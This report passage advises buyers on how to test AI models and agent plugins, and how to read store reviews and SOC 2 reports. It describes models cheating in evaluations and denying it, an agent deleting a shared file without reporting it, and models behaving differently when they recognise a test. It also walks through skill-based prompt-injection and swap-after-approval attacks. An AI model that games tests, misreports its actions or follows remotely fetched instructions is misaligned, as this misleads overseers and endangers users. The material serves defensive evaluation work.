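### Designing a behavioural test

Backdoors are a small part of what can go wrong with a model. To find the more ordinary failures, the buyer has to give the model tasks and record what it does.

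To test the earlier claim that a model for summarising support tickets will not put one customer's personal data into another's summary, the company would do better to use its own past tickets, with names and addresses replaced by invented ones, than a general collection of questions. Some tickets should include instructions from a hostile customer. The model should have the same tools and standing instructions it will have in use.

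How hard the tester should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model cannot help someone break into a network, the tester has to get the best performance out of it, because a failure might come only from a poor prompt or too few attempts. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the models' cyber safeguards before testing them on a simulated company network. The institute warns that its results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. A test like this is good evidence of what the model can do, but it does not measure how well the safeguards work.

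The tester also needs to read the record of each run, since a model can get a good score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. When asked, most of the models did not admit to cheating, according to Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

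A result should come with a measure of uncertainty. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by running each variant of 25 scenarios five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. As with the 3/n bound for clean sandbox runs, repeating the same scenarios would add much less evidence than writing new ones.

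A low failure rate per attempt can also make a model look safer than it is against repeated attacks. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 231 attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The dataset contains 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered questions such as whether the output would go to a user or to an evaluator. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

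The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores measure what models can recognise rather than what they notice unprompted. The scores also depend partly on who wrote the transcripts, because every model tended to judge text from Claude models to be more like real use. The researchers developed a correction for this, but the range above does not include it.

In some studies, models seldom mention unprompted that they may be in a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. But a model can recognise a test without writing it down. During safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the readings suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, up from 32–36% for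 three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema complains that the company does not say whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

Evidence on that question is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made harmful actions more likely in some cases. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of test awareness in the written reasoning of open-weight models and saw at most small effects on the answers. One possible reason for the difference is that deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning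 may not remove its awareness of the test.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, for example by taking a harmful action because it assumes a simulation has no consequences. The greater worry for a buyer is a model that behaves better in tests. Suppose the ticket summariser leaks data on 10% of hostile tickets in real use, but recognises 80% of the test tickets and handles all of those correctly. The measured leak rate would be 2%. Running more tickets of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate of 10%.

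Some evaluators have responded by withholding a verdict. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which covered extreme situations such as blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often said that it was in a test, so the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator also declined to give an alignment assessment for this reason. Withholding a verdict is frustrating for buyers, but it is better than giving a pass that means very little.

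Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected when a car was in an emissions laboratory, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

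A buyer can road-test a model by checking samples of its real work and comparing the failure rate with the one in the tests. Before that, the buyer can ask the model which test tickets look artificial and replace those. A buyer who has the weights can also try to adjust the model's internal activity so that it acts in the test as it would with real users. Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to act differently when it recognised a test.

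### Published scores as evidence

A buyer without time to run many tests may rely on the vendor's published scores. These can mislead even if the vendor reports every number accurately.

The model may have seen the test during training. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, was a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI published it in 2024 but in February 2026 stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement in some cases, and Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID.

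OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set), such as tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore probably struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. SWE-bench Verified measures ability rather than safety, but a public safety test can leak into training data in the same way.

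Vendors can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a safe model passes any given test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. A pass on a test the buyer chose in advance has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the vendor runs ten such tests and reports only one pass, the ratio falls to about 1.03, because an unsafe model has a 97% chance of passing at least one. The buyer should therefore choose the test in advance or ask for the results of every test the vendor ran.

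Private tests run by outsiders avoid much of this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 17 sets of tests and 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data, and says it publishes every result. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it.

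A model that does well on one of these tests will not necessarily do well on the others. Google's newest models were worse than OpenAI's at avoiding cheating but among the best at resisting malicious instructions in the material they read. Resisting such instructions matters more to the buyer of a ticket summariser.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Keeping tests private is harder with a hosted model, because the tester has to send the questions to the vendor's servers. The vendor could then study or train on them, unless it has agreed not to.

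### Open weights and hosted models

A buyer who downloads a model's weights can record a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file does. The buyer can then confirm that the model in use in June is the one that passed the tests in January. The buyer can also retest the model whenever someone invents a better method. But nobody fixes the model's flaws automatically, and if the buyer retrains it, the earlier results no longer describe the model in use.

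With a hosted model, the vendor can fix flaws for everyone at once, but the buyer knows less about what it is testing. One product name can cover two models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that another model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some sensitive topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

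*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains how the arrangement complicated independent testing. The testing company Artificial Analysis got answers from Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks and included them in a blended score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal by Fable 5 as a failure. Publishing both is more useful to a buyer, because the blended score measures what a customer receives and the stricter one measures how much Fable 5 contributes.

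Hosted safeguards can also change while the product name stays the same. Two days after the launch, Anthropic noted in a changelog that it had updated the behaviour of one set of safeguards. A tester who finished checking them on 10 June would have had to repeat the tests on 11 June.

Anthropic disclosed both of these facts, but a buyer cannot count on every vendor to do so. One precaution is to send the model the same test prompts every day. Suppose 100 prompts produce one failure on an average day, and the buyer investigates whenever there are four or more failures. False alarms would occur on about 2% of days. If the true failure rate rose from 1% to 5%, the buyer would have about a 74% chance of noticing on the first day. The prompts should look like ordinary work, since a vendor that recognised them could route them to the old model.

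### Claims that outside testing can support

The table applies these methods to six claims that a vendor might make about a model.

| Claim | Best evidence an outsider can get | Support today |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the file will not run the supplier's code | A safe file format and no custom code | Strong |
| The model leaks data on fewer than 1% of tickets like the buyer's | At least 300 varied test tickets with no leak, then checks on real work | Fairly strong for ordinary tickets, weaker for hostile ones |
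| The model cannot carry out a particular kind of attack | Skilled testers who fail to get it to do so, with safeguards off | Moderate, until someone finds a better way to use the model |
| A hosted model will be as safe in six months as it is now | Daily test prompts and a promise of notice before changes | Weak |
| The model has no backdoor | A trigger scan and varied tests | Weak |
| The model behaves equally well when it sees no sign of a test | Comparisons between tests and real work | Weak, especially for rare and serious harms |

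Claims about frequent, recognisable failures are the easiest to test because the buyer can keep checking them during real use. This does not work for a harm so serious that it must never happen. The developer's internal information may help with such a harm, but a buyer who sees only the model's answers cannot rule it out and should limit what the model can access.

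## Store review and changes made after approval

A buyer that limits what a model can access still has to decide which plugins to allow, and few buyers can scan, sandbox and read every plugin they consider. A store can do these checks once for everyone who installs the plugin. Apple has run such a store since 2008, and the record of phone and browser stores gives some idea of what newer agent stores can achieve.

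### How phone and browser stores review software

To publish an iPhone app, a developer pays Apple an annual fee, confirms their identity and uploads the app. Software checks the files, a human reviewer tries the app, and every update goes through review again. Apple reported that it reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected more than 1.9 million, about a quarter. It has said its review team has more than 500 people. If 500 people shared the work evenly, each would handle about 300 submissions in a 40-hour week, or one every eight minutes, which is enough time to notice a broken login page but not to study the code.

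Google Play also combines automated and human review. A developer with a new personal account must test an app with at least 12 people for two weeks before publishing it, which makes throwaway accounts slower to set up. Google reported blocking 1.75 million apps that broke its policies in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024. The fall could mean that fewer people tried to publish bad apps, or that Google caught a smaller share of them. Neither company publishes the share of unsafe apps that pass.

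The Chrome Web Store reviews browser extensions, which are the closest of the three to agent plugins because many can read every page a user visits. Reviews tend to take longer for extensions that ask for broad access. Chrome's current rules require an extension to include all its code in the package, so a developer may not load new code from a server after the review. Apple and Google Play have similar rules for apps.

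These companies also control the system the software runs on. An iPhone app cannot open another app's files, and it has to ask the user before reading the phone's location or contacts. If a reviewer misses something harmful in a torch app, the app still cannot read the user's email. A Claude Code plugin usually has all the user's permissions, so a mistake by its reviewer can do much more damage.

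Google can also disable harmful apps on people's Android phones and malicious extensions in their browsers after approving them by mistake. When Apple removes an app from its store, copies already installed normally keep working.

### Failures of store review

In 2013, Tielei Wang and colleagues at Georgia Tech planted flaws in an app called Jekyll and got it through Apple's review. After approval, they used the flaws to rearrange the app's existing code into functions that the reviewer had never seen. The app downloaded no new code, so a rule against downloading code would not have stopped it.

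An outsider can also take over an honest developer's account. In December 2024, an attacker tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into granting access to its Chrome Web Store account, then uploaded a version of the company's extension that stole login sessions. The new version passed Google's review and stayed available for about a day. The extension had about 400,000 users, and Chrome updates extensions automatically.

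The clearest measurement of a store's review was published in 2020 and concerns voice assistants. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Long Cheng and colleagues wrote 234 Alexa skills that deliberately broke Amazon's content or privacy rules. Amazon certified 193 on the first attempt and eventually all 234. Google certified 148 of the 381 rule-breaking "actions" the researchers submitted for its assistant.

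Even if Google had passed every harmless action, the likelihood ratio of a pass would have been at most 2.6. Amazon's would have been at most 1.2 on the first attempt and 1 after resubmission. These figures are weak evidence of how either company reviews software today, and many of the violations were less serious than stealing passwords. But an Alexa skill's code, like a remote MCP server's, could run on the developer's own server, where the developer could change it after certification.

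### What the agent stores check

The table compares six stores for agent add-ons, based on their operators' policies and announcements. The entries for ClawHub and Skills.sh also draw on the work of Holzbauer and colleagues. The OpenAI entry describes the company's rules when it opened its app directory to submissions in December 2025.

| Store | Before listing | When something changes |
|---|---|---|
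| Anthropic's plugin directory | Automated checks and a security scan, then usually a human reviewer | The same scan for every version, and by default a reviewer publishes each one |
| Anthropic's connectors directory (remote MCP servers) | An automated policy scan, plus tests of each tool for "Verified" connectors | The developer can change the tools without resubmitting |
| OpenAI's app directory | Review by OpenAI | Changes to the tools' names or descriptions need a new review |
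| Cursor's plugin marketplace | Manual review | Manual review of every update |
| ClawHub | An antivirus service and a language model | Daily rescans, announced in February 2026 |
| Skills.sh | No approval step, but it displays results from outside scanners | The user gets whatever is in the author's repository |

Anthropic has the most detailed public rules for plugins. Developers must show that they have write access to the plugin's GitHub repository and answer questions about what data the plugin stores or sends elsewhere. Anthropic then scans the latest version. If a later version fails the scan or needs a closer look, the directory keeps offering the last approved one. Anthropic can let later versions that pass the scan go live without human review, so buyers cannot assume that a person checked the latest version of every plugin.

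Cursor, a coding tool with its own agent, publishes plugin updates to its marketplace only after manual review. The marketplace version can therefore lag behind the author's, according to a reply in the user forum thread *Plugin Update & Version Management*. Approved updates install automatically for users, which is convenient but leaves little time for a company that wants to do its own checks.

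The rules for remote servers are looser. Most third-party servers in Anthropic's directory carry a "Community" label, which means Anthropic has screened them but not reviewed them in depth. For the "Verified" label, reviewers test every tool. Anthropic warns that even this "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that such changes needed no resubmission and that there was "no scheduled re-review".

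Anthropic chooses servers for the closer review mainly because they look highly useful to its customers. This probably favours popular servers, so a little-used server with access to a company's payroll may never be chosen.

Vendors label their own tools, and according to Anthropic, Claude can run those marked as read-only without asking the user each time. A vendor could pass review with an accurate read-only label and later change what the tool does on its server. OpenAI's rule would cover a change to the tool's name or description, but not to the code behind it.

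Anthropic reserves the right to test listed software at any time, and its policy commits it to initial and ongoing reviews. But under its directory terms, it is "not obligated to monitor" what developers list. A buyer should therefore not rely on later reviews unless the store commits to checking each change.

Skills.sh has the weakest check on publishers. Holzbauer and colleagues found that it does not authenticate them. The site adds a skill when the Skills.sh command-line tool reports that somebody has installed it. ClawHub requires a GitHub account and distributes its own copies of skills, which protects users if the author's repository later changes hands.

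### Which customers get Anthropic's malware scan

Anthropic scans every version of a plugin before it goes live in the public plugin directory, regardless of who installs it later. A separate scanner, which examines third-party skills and plugins when a customer's staff upload or edit them, is limited to Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (November 2026) is therefore partly right that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only for companies on its Enterprise plan.

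When a company on the cheaper Team plan installs a plugin from Anthropic's directory, Anthropic has already scanned it. If an employee uploads a skill from a stranger's website, the company gets no scan. This is a serious gap, because nobody else is likely to have checked that skill.

The Enterprise scanner returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two minutes. An administrator can allow a blocked skill, but only for that version, and Anthropic scans the next one. The scanner does not cover MCP servers, or skills added before someone turned it on. It is also unavailable to organisations that use certain strict privacy settings, including those for American health data, so some of the customers with the most sensitive information have to do their own checks.

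### When the approved component is not the one that runs

In June 2026, AIR, a security company, tested the defences of several stores and scanners. It wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which helped users design a web page with a Google tool. The skill included a link to a website that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR, and instructed the agent to follow the setup instructions there. At first, the link led to Google's real documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those on Skills.sh.

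AIR then got the skill added to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars (users' bookmarks, often taken as a sign of quality) and advertised the skill on Instagram. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but it could have done anything the agent had permission to do.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. No outsider has confirmed this number, and AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time. The method is better supported. Johannes Hoppe, a software trainer, traced the skill's public history on GitHub for *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) and found the file still available in September. Hoppe noted that an honest author could have written almost all of the same instructions, and that only the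 address was wrong.

Scanning the same files more carefully would have helped only if the scanner had recognised that address as false. Checking the linked page before the swap would not have helped, because it showed the real documentation. Anthropic requires developers in its directories to control the web addresses their software uses, and AIR's skill could have met that requirement because AIR did control its address. But Anthropic also forbids skills that direct Claude to fetch instructions from outside sources, and a reviewer who applied that rule should have rejected the skill.

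Attackers have used a similar delay in practice. In August, the security company Zenity reported that someone had copied skills on Skills.sh under similar names, left the copies harmless while they gained users, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* cites Zenity's count of more than 1.7 million installations for one family of these skills. This is a count of installations, not people, and Zenity could not say how many people lost data. Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but users still had to delete the ones they had installed.

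The 121 skills that strangers could have hijacked through abandoned GitHub accounts are a smaller but better documented problem. Holzbauer and colleagues traced them to seven repositories, five behind 77 skills on Skills.sh and two behind 44 on SkillsDirectory. The researchers registered and kept the abandoned account names so that nobody else could use them. Because they had to register each account by hand, they tested only repositories with at least five stars and probably missed some smaller ones. Most of the skills had few users, with a median of 25 downloads on Skills.sh.

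AIR has published much larger numbers for the same kind of takeover, 925 skills and 134,000 agents, though these are again the company's own figures. Both studies support having stores keep their own copy of each skill they list as a precaution.

Many marketplaces try to prevent such swaps by pinning, which means recording the exact version that a reviewer approved and telling the agent to install only that one. In September, AIR disclosed a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in how the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI handled pinning. The agents requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version.

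Automatic updates made this worse. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins by default, so an attacker could have replaced an installed plugin without the user doing anything. Trent also reports that AIR told the companies about the flaw in June, about three months before publishing it.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* claims that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, and mentions that customers of AIR's own products were safe. AIR has an obvious interest in alarming buyers, since it sells a product that Townsend (2026) describes as a firewall for agents in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. But AIR is not the only source of evidence for the flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released fixes. By 21 September, Microsoft had not fixed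 Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

### Keeping the approval tied to what runs

A buyer can start by fixing, or "pinning", the exact version of each plugin. For the email plugin, recording "version 2.4.1" is not enough, because its author could change the files and keep the number. On GitHub, every saved state of a project has a long identifier calculated from its contents, and the buyer should record that instead. Without it, the buyer may not know that the files have changed. Red Hat warns that reinstalling an unpinned plugin installs whatever is in the author's repository at that moment.

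A buyer who pins the plugin to version 2.4.1 keeps any security flaw that the author fixes in 2.4.2. Pinning the plugin's own files also does not cover other software that its scripts download during installation, so the buyer has to pin that software separately.

The buyer's software should then verify the files' hash each time it loads the plugin. This step was missing in Plugin4Shell. AIR argues that a marketplace cannot solve the problem alone, because the agent fetches the files and only the agent can check what arrived. The check should cover every file, and the buyer should keep the approved hash somewhere the plugin cannot write, so that a malicious script cannot change both the files and the hash.

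A matching hash shows only that the files are the ones somebody approved, and those files may already have been harmful. The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the files, so it would not have changed when AIR replaced its web page.

The buyer should therefore forbid instructions that load from elsewhere, or pin them to a fixed version. If a skill needs a setup guide, its author can put a copy in the skill's folder, where a scanner can read it and the hash covers it. The copy will go out of date, which is inconvenient for a product that changes every week, but the buyer can review a new copy with the next version.

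This works less well for plugins that need live information. A weather skill has to contact a weather service, and an email plugin has to read new email. Either could bring in text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. For a remote MCP server, the buyer can record the tool list and descriptions and block the server if they change. But the buyer has to rely on the vendor's promise to announce changes to the code behind those tools.

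Signatures help establish where a plugin's files came from. The publisher signs the plugin with a secret key, and the buyer's software checks the signature before installing the plugin. A stranger who takes over an abandoned GitHub account can publish under the old name but cannot produce the old publisher's signature. The buyer has to require the same key, however, because the stranger can sign the plugin with a new one.

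A related record, called provenance, describes how someone produced a package and from which source code. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry framework, grades this record. Its levels for building software are:

| SLSA build level | What the buyer gets | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Someone forges or edits the record |
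| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Someone tampers with the package while the service is building it |
| 3 | A signed record from a build service with stronger protection against tampering | The source code itself is harmful |

Level 3 would make it hard for an attacker to add a password stealer to the package without leaving a trace in the source code. It would not stop an author from writing a password stealer and building it properly. AIR could have signed brand-landingpage and earned level 3 for it. The Cyberhaven attack shows another limit, because attackers published the harmful version through the company's own account. A signature shows whose key was used to sign a plugin, but not whether the plugin is safe.

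Every update then needs its own scan, and new sandbox tests if it affects anything sensitive. The old version stays in use until the new one passes. Because this delays urgent security fixes, the buyer needs a way to have them checked first.

A hostile supplier can also keep submitting malicious updates until one passes. If a scanner misses 5% of malicious updates and each attempt is independent, a supplier who submits ten has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. When a new version fails the security scan, Anthropic's plugin directory sensibly holds later versions until a reviewer clears the plugin. A buyer can similarly stop accepting automatic approvals for a supplier's updates after one serious failure.

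Finally, someone must be able to revoke a plugin that turns out to be harmful, including on machines where it is already installed. According to Novaknown, Microsoft's store for its VS Code editor uninstalls blocked extensions from users' machines. When a developer withdraws a plugin from Anthropic's directory, existing users stop receiving updates, but Anthropic says only that their copies "may be removed". A company can avoid depending on the store by keeping a list of which plugins run on which computers and giving an administrator a way to turn them off.

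Revoking a plugin cannot recover data it has already sent out. If the plugin has read a file of passwords, the company has to replace every password in that file. The plugin may also have changed other settings so that its code keeps running after someone deletes the plugin. In that case, the safest option is to wipe the computer and set it up again.

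## Reading a SOC 2 report

A buyer can check the hash of a plugin's files, but not of a program on the vendor's server. The email plugin uses a remote server, so its buyer depends on how the vendor operates, including who can log in, who approves code changes and whether anyone deletes old messages. Vendors often answer such questions with a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls. A control is a procedure or setting meant to prevent or catch a problem, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every code change.

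### What the accountant examines

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), and only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign a report. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), a podcast from the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, institute vice president Amy Pawlicki compares the level of assurance to that of an audit of a company's accounts. She also stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. The examinations differ so much that a buyer learns very little from a "SOC 2 certified" badge and needs to read the report itself.

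The accountant measures the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. A report can cover one or more of them. The email plugin vendor's promise to delete messages within 24 hours belongs mainly under confidentiality or privacy, so a report on security alone may not cover it.

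The criteria are broad aims, and each vendor chooses its own controls to meet them. As with a Common Criteria security target, this gives the vendor a good deal of influence over what the auditor examines. The control "Management reviews access periodically" is much easier to satisfy than "The head of engineering reviews the list of people with server access every quarter". AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026), a page from an accounting firm, warns that broadly worded controls "may be easy to pass" but provide little assurance.

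There are two types of report. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. Suppose the email plugin's vendor introduces its code approval rule on 30 March. The vendor could get a clean Type I report dated 31 March, before any engineer has had to follow the rule. For a Type II report on the whole year, the auditor would check a sample of the year's code changes for approvals.

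### The report in reading order

The auditor's opinion usually comes first. An unqualified, or clean, opinion means that the controls were adequate. A qualified opinion means that they were adequate except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means that the problems were too widespread for a qualified one. An auditor who could not get enough evidence issues a disclaimer instead of an opinion. The buyer should also check the dates and the name of the system, because a vendor with several products may send a clean report on the wrong product.

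Management's assertion comes next, in which the vendor's managers state that their description of the system is accurate and that the controls met the criteria. The assertion is self-attestation, but the auditor then has to test it.

The vendor also writes the system description, which sets out the software, people, procedures and data that the examination covers. A plugin buyer should check that it includes the MCP server. If the vendor has sold a web application for years and added the server recently, the description may cover only the application.

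The description should also name important subcontractors, such as the company that hosts the vendor's servers. Vendors can include a subcontractor's controls in the examination, but they commonly exclude them, which accountants call the carve-out method. The vendor then lists the controls it assumes the subcontractor has. If the email plugin sends messages to another company's model to be summarised, and the report excludes that company, the auditor has not checked how long the company keeps the messages. The buyer would need a second report from the model company, and that report may have its own exclusions.

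Another list sets out the controls that the vendor expects of its customers, such as turning on two-factor login and closing the accounts of staff who leave. The auditor does not check whether customers do these things. If the email plugin's vendor expects a person to read every draft before it is sent, a company that lets its agent send drafts automatically has removed one of those controls.

The longest part of a Type II report is normally a table of controls, tests and results. To test a control, the auditor may ask staff about it, watch them carry it out, inspect records or repeat the procedure independently. Asking staff provides the weakest evidence. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) warns that an auditor who rushes a report may rely too heavily on taking the client's word.

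An exception is a case where the auditor found that a control had not worked. It does not automatically lead to a qualified opinion, since another control may have addressed the same risk. A buyer who reads only the opinion could therefore miss, for example, that three former employees kept their server access for a month. The vendor's explanation of an exception often appears in a final section that the auditor's opinion does not cover.

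A SOC 2 report describes the past, so a report on 2026 does not cover the buyer's claim about the server from January to June 2027. Vendors often fill this gap with a bridge letter stating that nothing important has changed since the reporting period ended. No auditor checks the letter, so the buyer has only the vendor's word for those months.

### What a clean sample proves

An auditor cannot look at everything that happened in a year and usually tests a sample. Suppose the vendor made 2,000 code changes, and in 5% of them (100 changes) nobody gave the required approval. The auditor picks 25 changes at random. Each has a 95% chance of being properly approved, so the chance that the whole sample is clean is about

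0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

The auditor would thus find no exception about 28% of the time, even though the vendor had skipped the control 100 times. The same calculation for other failure rates, and for a sample of 60, gives:

| True failure rate | Chance that 25 items show no failure | Chance that 60 items show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.4% | Practically zero |

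A clean sample of 25 is good evidence that the vendor does not routinely ignore its own rule, but poor evidence that it always follows the rule, which matters if one failure is enough to cause harm. If a dishonest employee slipped a password stealer into one of the 2,000 changes, the sample would have a 1 in 80 chance of including that change. Even then, the auditor would look for an approval, which a careless colleague may well have given, and would probably not read the code.

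The calculation also depends on the auditor sampling from a complete list of changes. If the vendor supplies the list and leaves out emergency changes made at night, no sample size will reveal them. The auditor should therefore compare the list with another record, such as the server's log of new versions.

A few exceptions are normal. Suppose an auditor tests 60 controls with 25 items each, and each control fails just once in 1,000 times. The chance of finding no exceptions among the 1,500 items is still only about 22%. A report with two minor exceptions and a sensible explanation may be more convincing than a spotless one, since it suggests that the auditor actually checked, though a spotless report is not suspicious in itself.

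### Safe company, unsafe plugin

A SOC 2 report covers an organisation's controls but does not establish whether a plugin or model behaves safely. The four claims about the email plugin show how much this distinction matters.

The report is most useful for checking the claim that nobody reads a message on the vendor's server more than 24 hours after it arrives. An auditor can inspect the deletion settings, look for old messages and check who had access. A buyer could hardly get this evidence any other way.

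A SOC 2 report is much less useful for the claim that a malicious email cannot make the agent pass messages to an outsider. The vendor may have a control that requires a security test before each release. The auditor can confirm that the tests took place, but the tests might have been poor, or the vendor might have released the plugin even though it failed. Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the buyer's own model, which is outside the vendor's system.

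Proper code approval is at best indirect evidence for the claims about the plugin's local scripts and about deleting mail. A scan or a sandbox test would be more informative. A vendor with careful procedures probably writes safer plugins on average, but a clean report would make these claims only slightly more likely to be true.

A SOC 2 report on an AI model provider has the same gap. The auditor might confirm that few employees can change the weights and that the company keeps customers' prompts confidential, but the model could still give dangerous medical advice to every customer.

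### The Delve allegations

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sold software for preparing SOC 2 reports, of arranging reports for which nobody had done the audit work. In *Delve*, the writer, DeepDelver (2026), describes working for one of the company's customers and investigating with people from several others.

According to this account, Delve gave customers ready-made board minutes, risk assessments and records of security exercises, which they could accept with a click even if no meeting or exercise had taken place. A public "trust page" listed the customer's security measures before the customer had done any work. The page for DeepDelver's own employer mentioned a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a system, but the company had only run an automated scan. The most serious allegation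 is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance and that audit firms simply signed them.

DeepDelver admits the employer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. If the account is right, some customers were victims but also partly to blame.

Some of the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of reports. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, describes an analysis that found nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* recounts that DeepDelver also compared 322 trust pages and found the same set of controls on 321.

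Delve denied the accusations. It told customers and the press that it did not issue reports, that independent auditors were responsible for the opinions, and that what looked like ready-made evidence was standard templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Delve's founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" in a video on 3 April. Karun Kaushik, the chief executive, also said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. According to a news summary by AllMind, he acknowledged gaps in the company's processes, attributed them to rapid growth, and offered customers free new audits.

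Templates could explain part of the similarity. Honest audit firms also use standard wording in their opinions. A shared typing error shows that the reports have a common source, but it does not show that a board meeting never happened. Templates are a weaker defence against the allegation about timing. IANS describes claims that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and an auditor cannot know in June how well a control will work through December. The defence would then have to be that the conclusions were drafts that the auditors later tested and could change. The auditors' working papers could settle this, but they are not public.

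This makes the audit firms central to the affair. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months used one of two firms, Accorp and Gradient, and calls the firms behind the reports certification mills. Delve replied that customers could choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network were widely used. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to DevelopmentCorporate, a consultancy. Delve is right that the auditor is responsible for the opinion, but if nobody tested the controls, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and it would make little difference to a buyer who wrote the conclusion.

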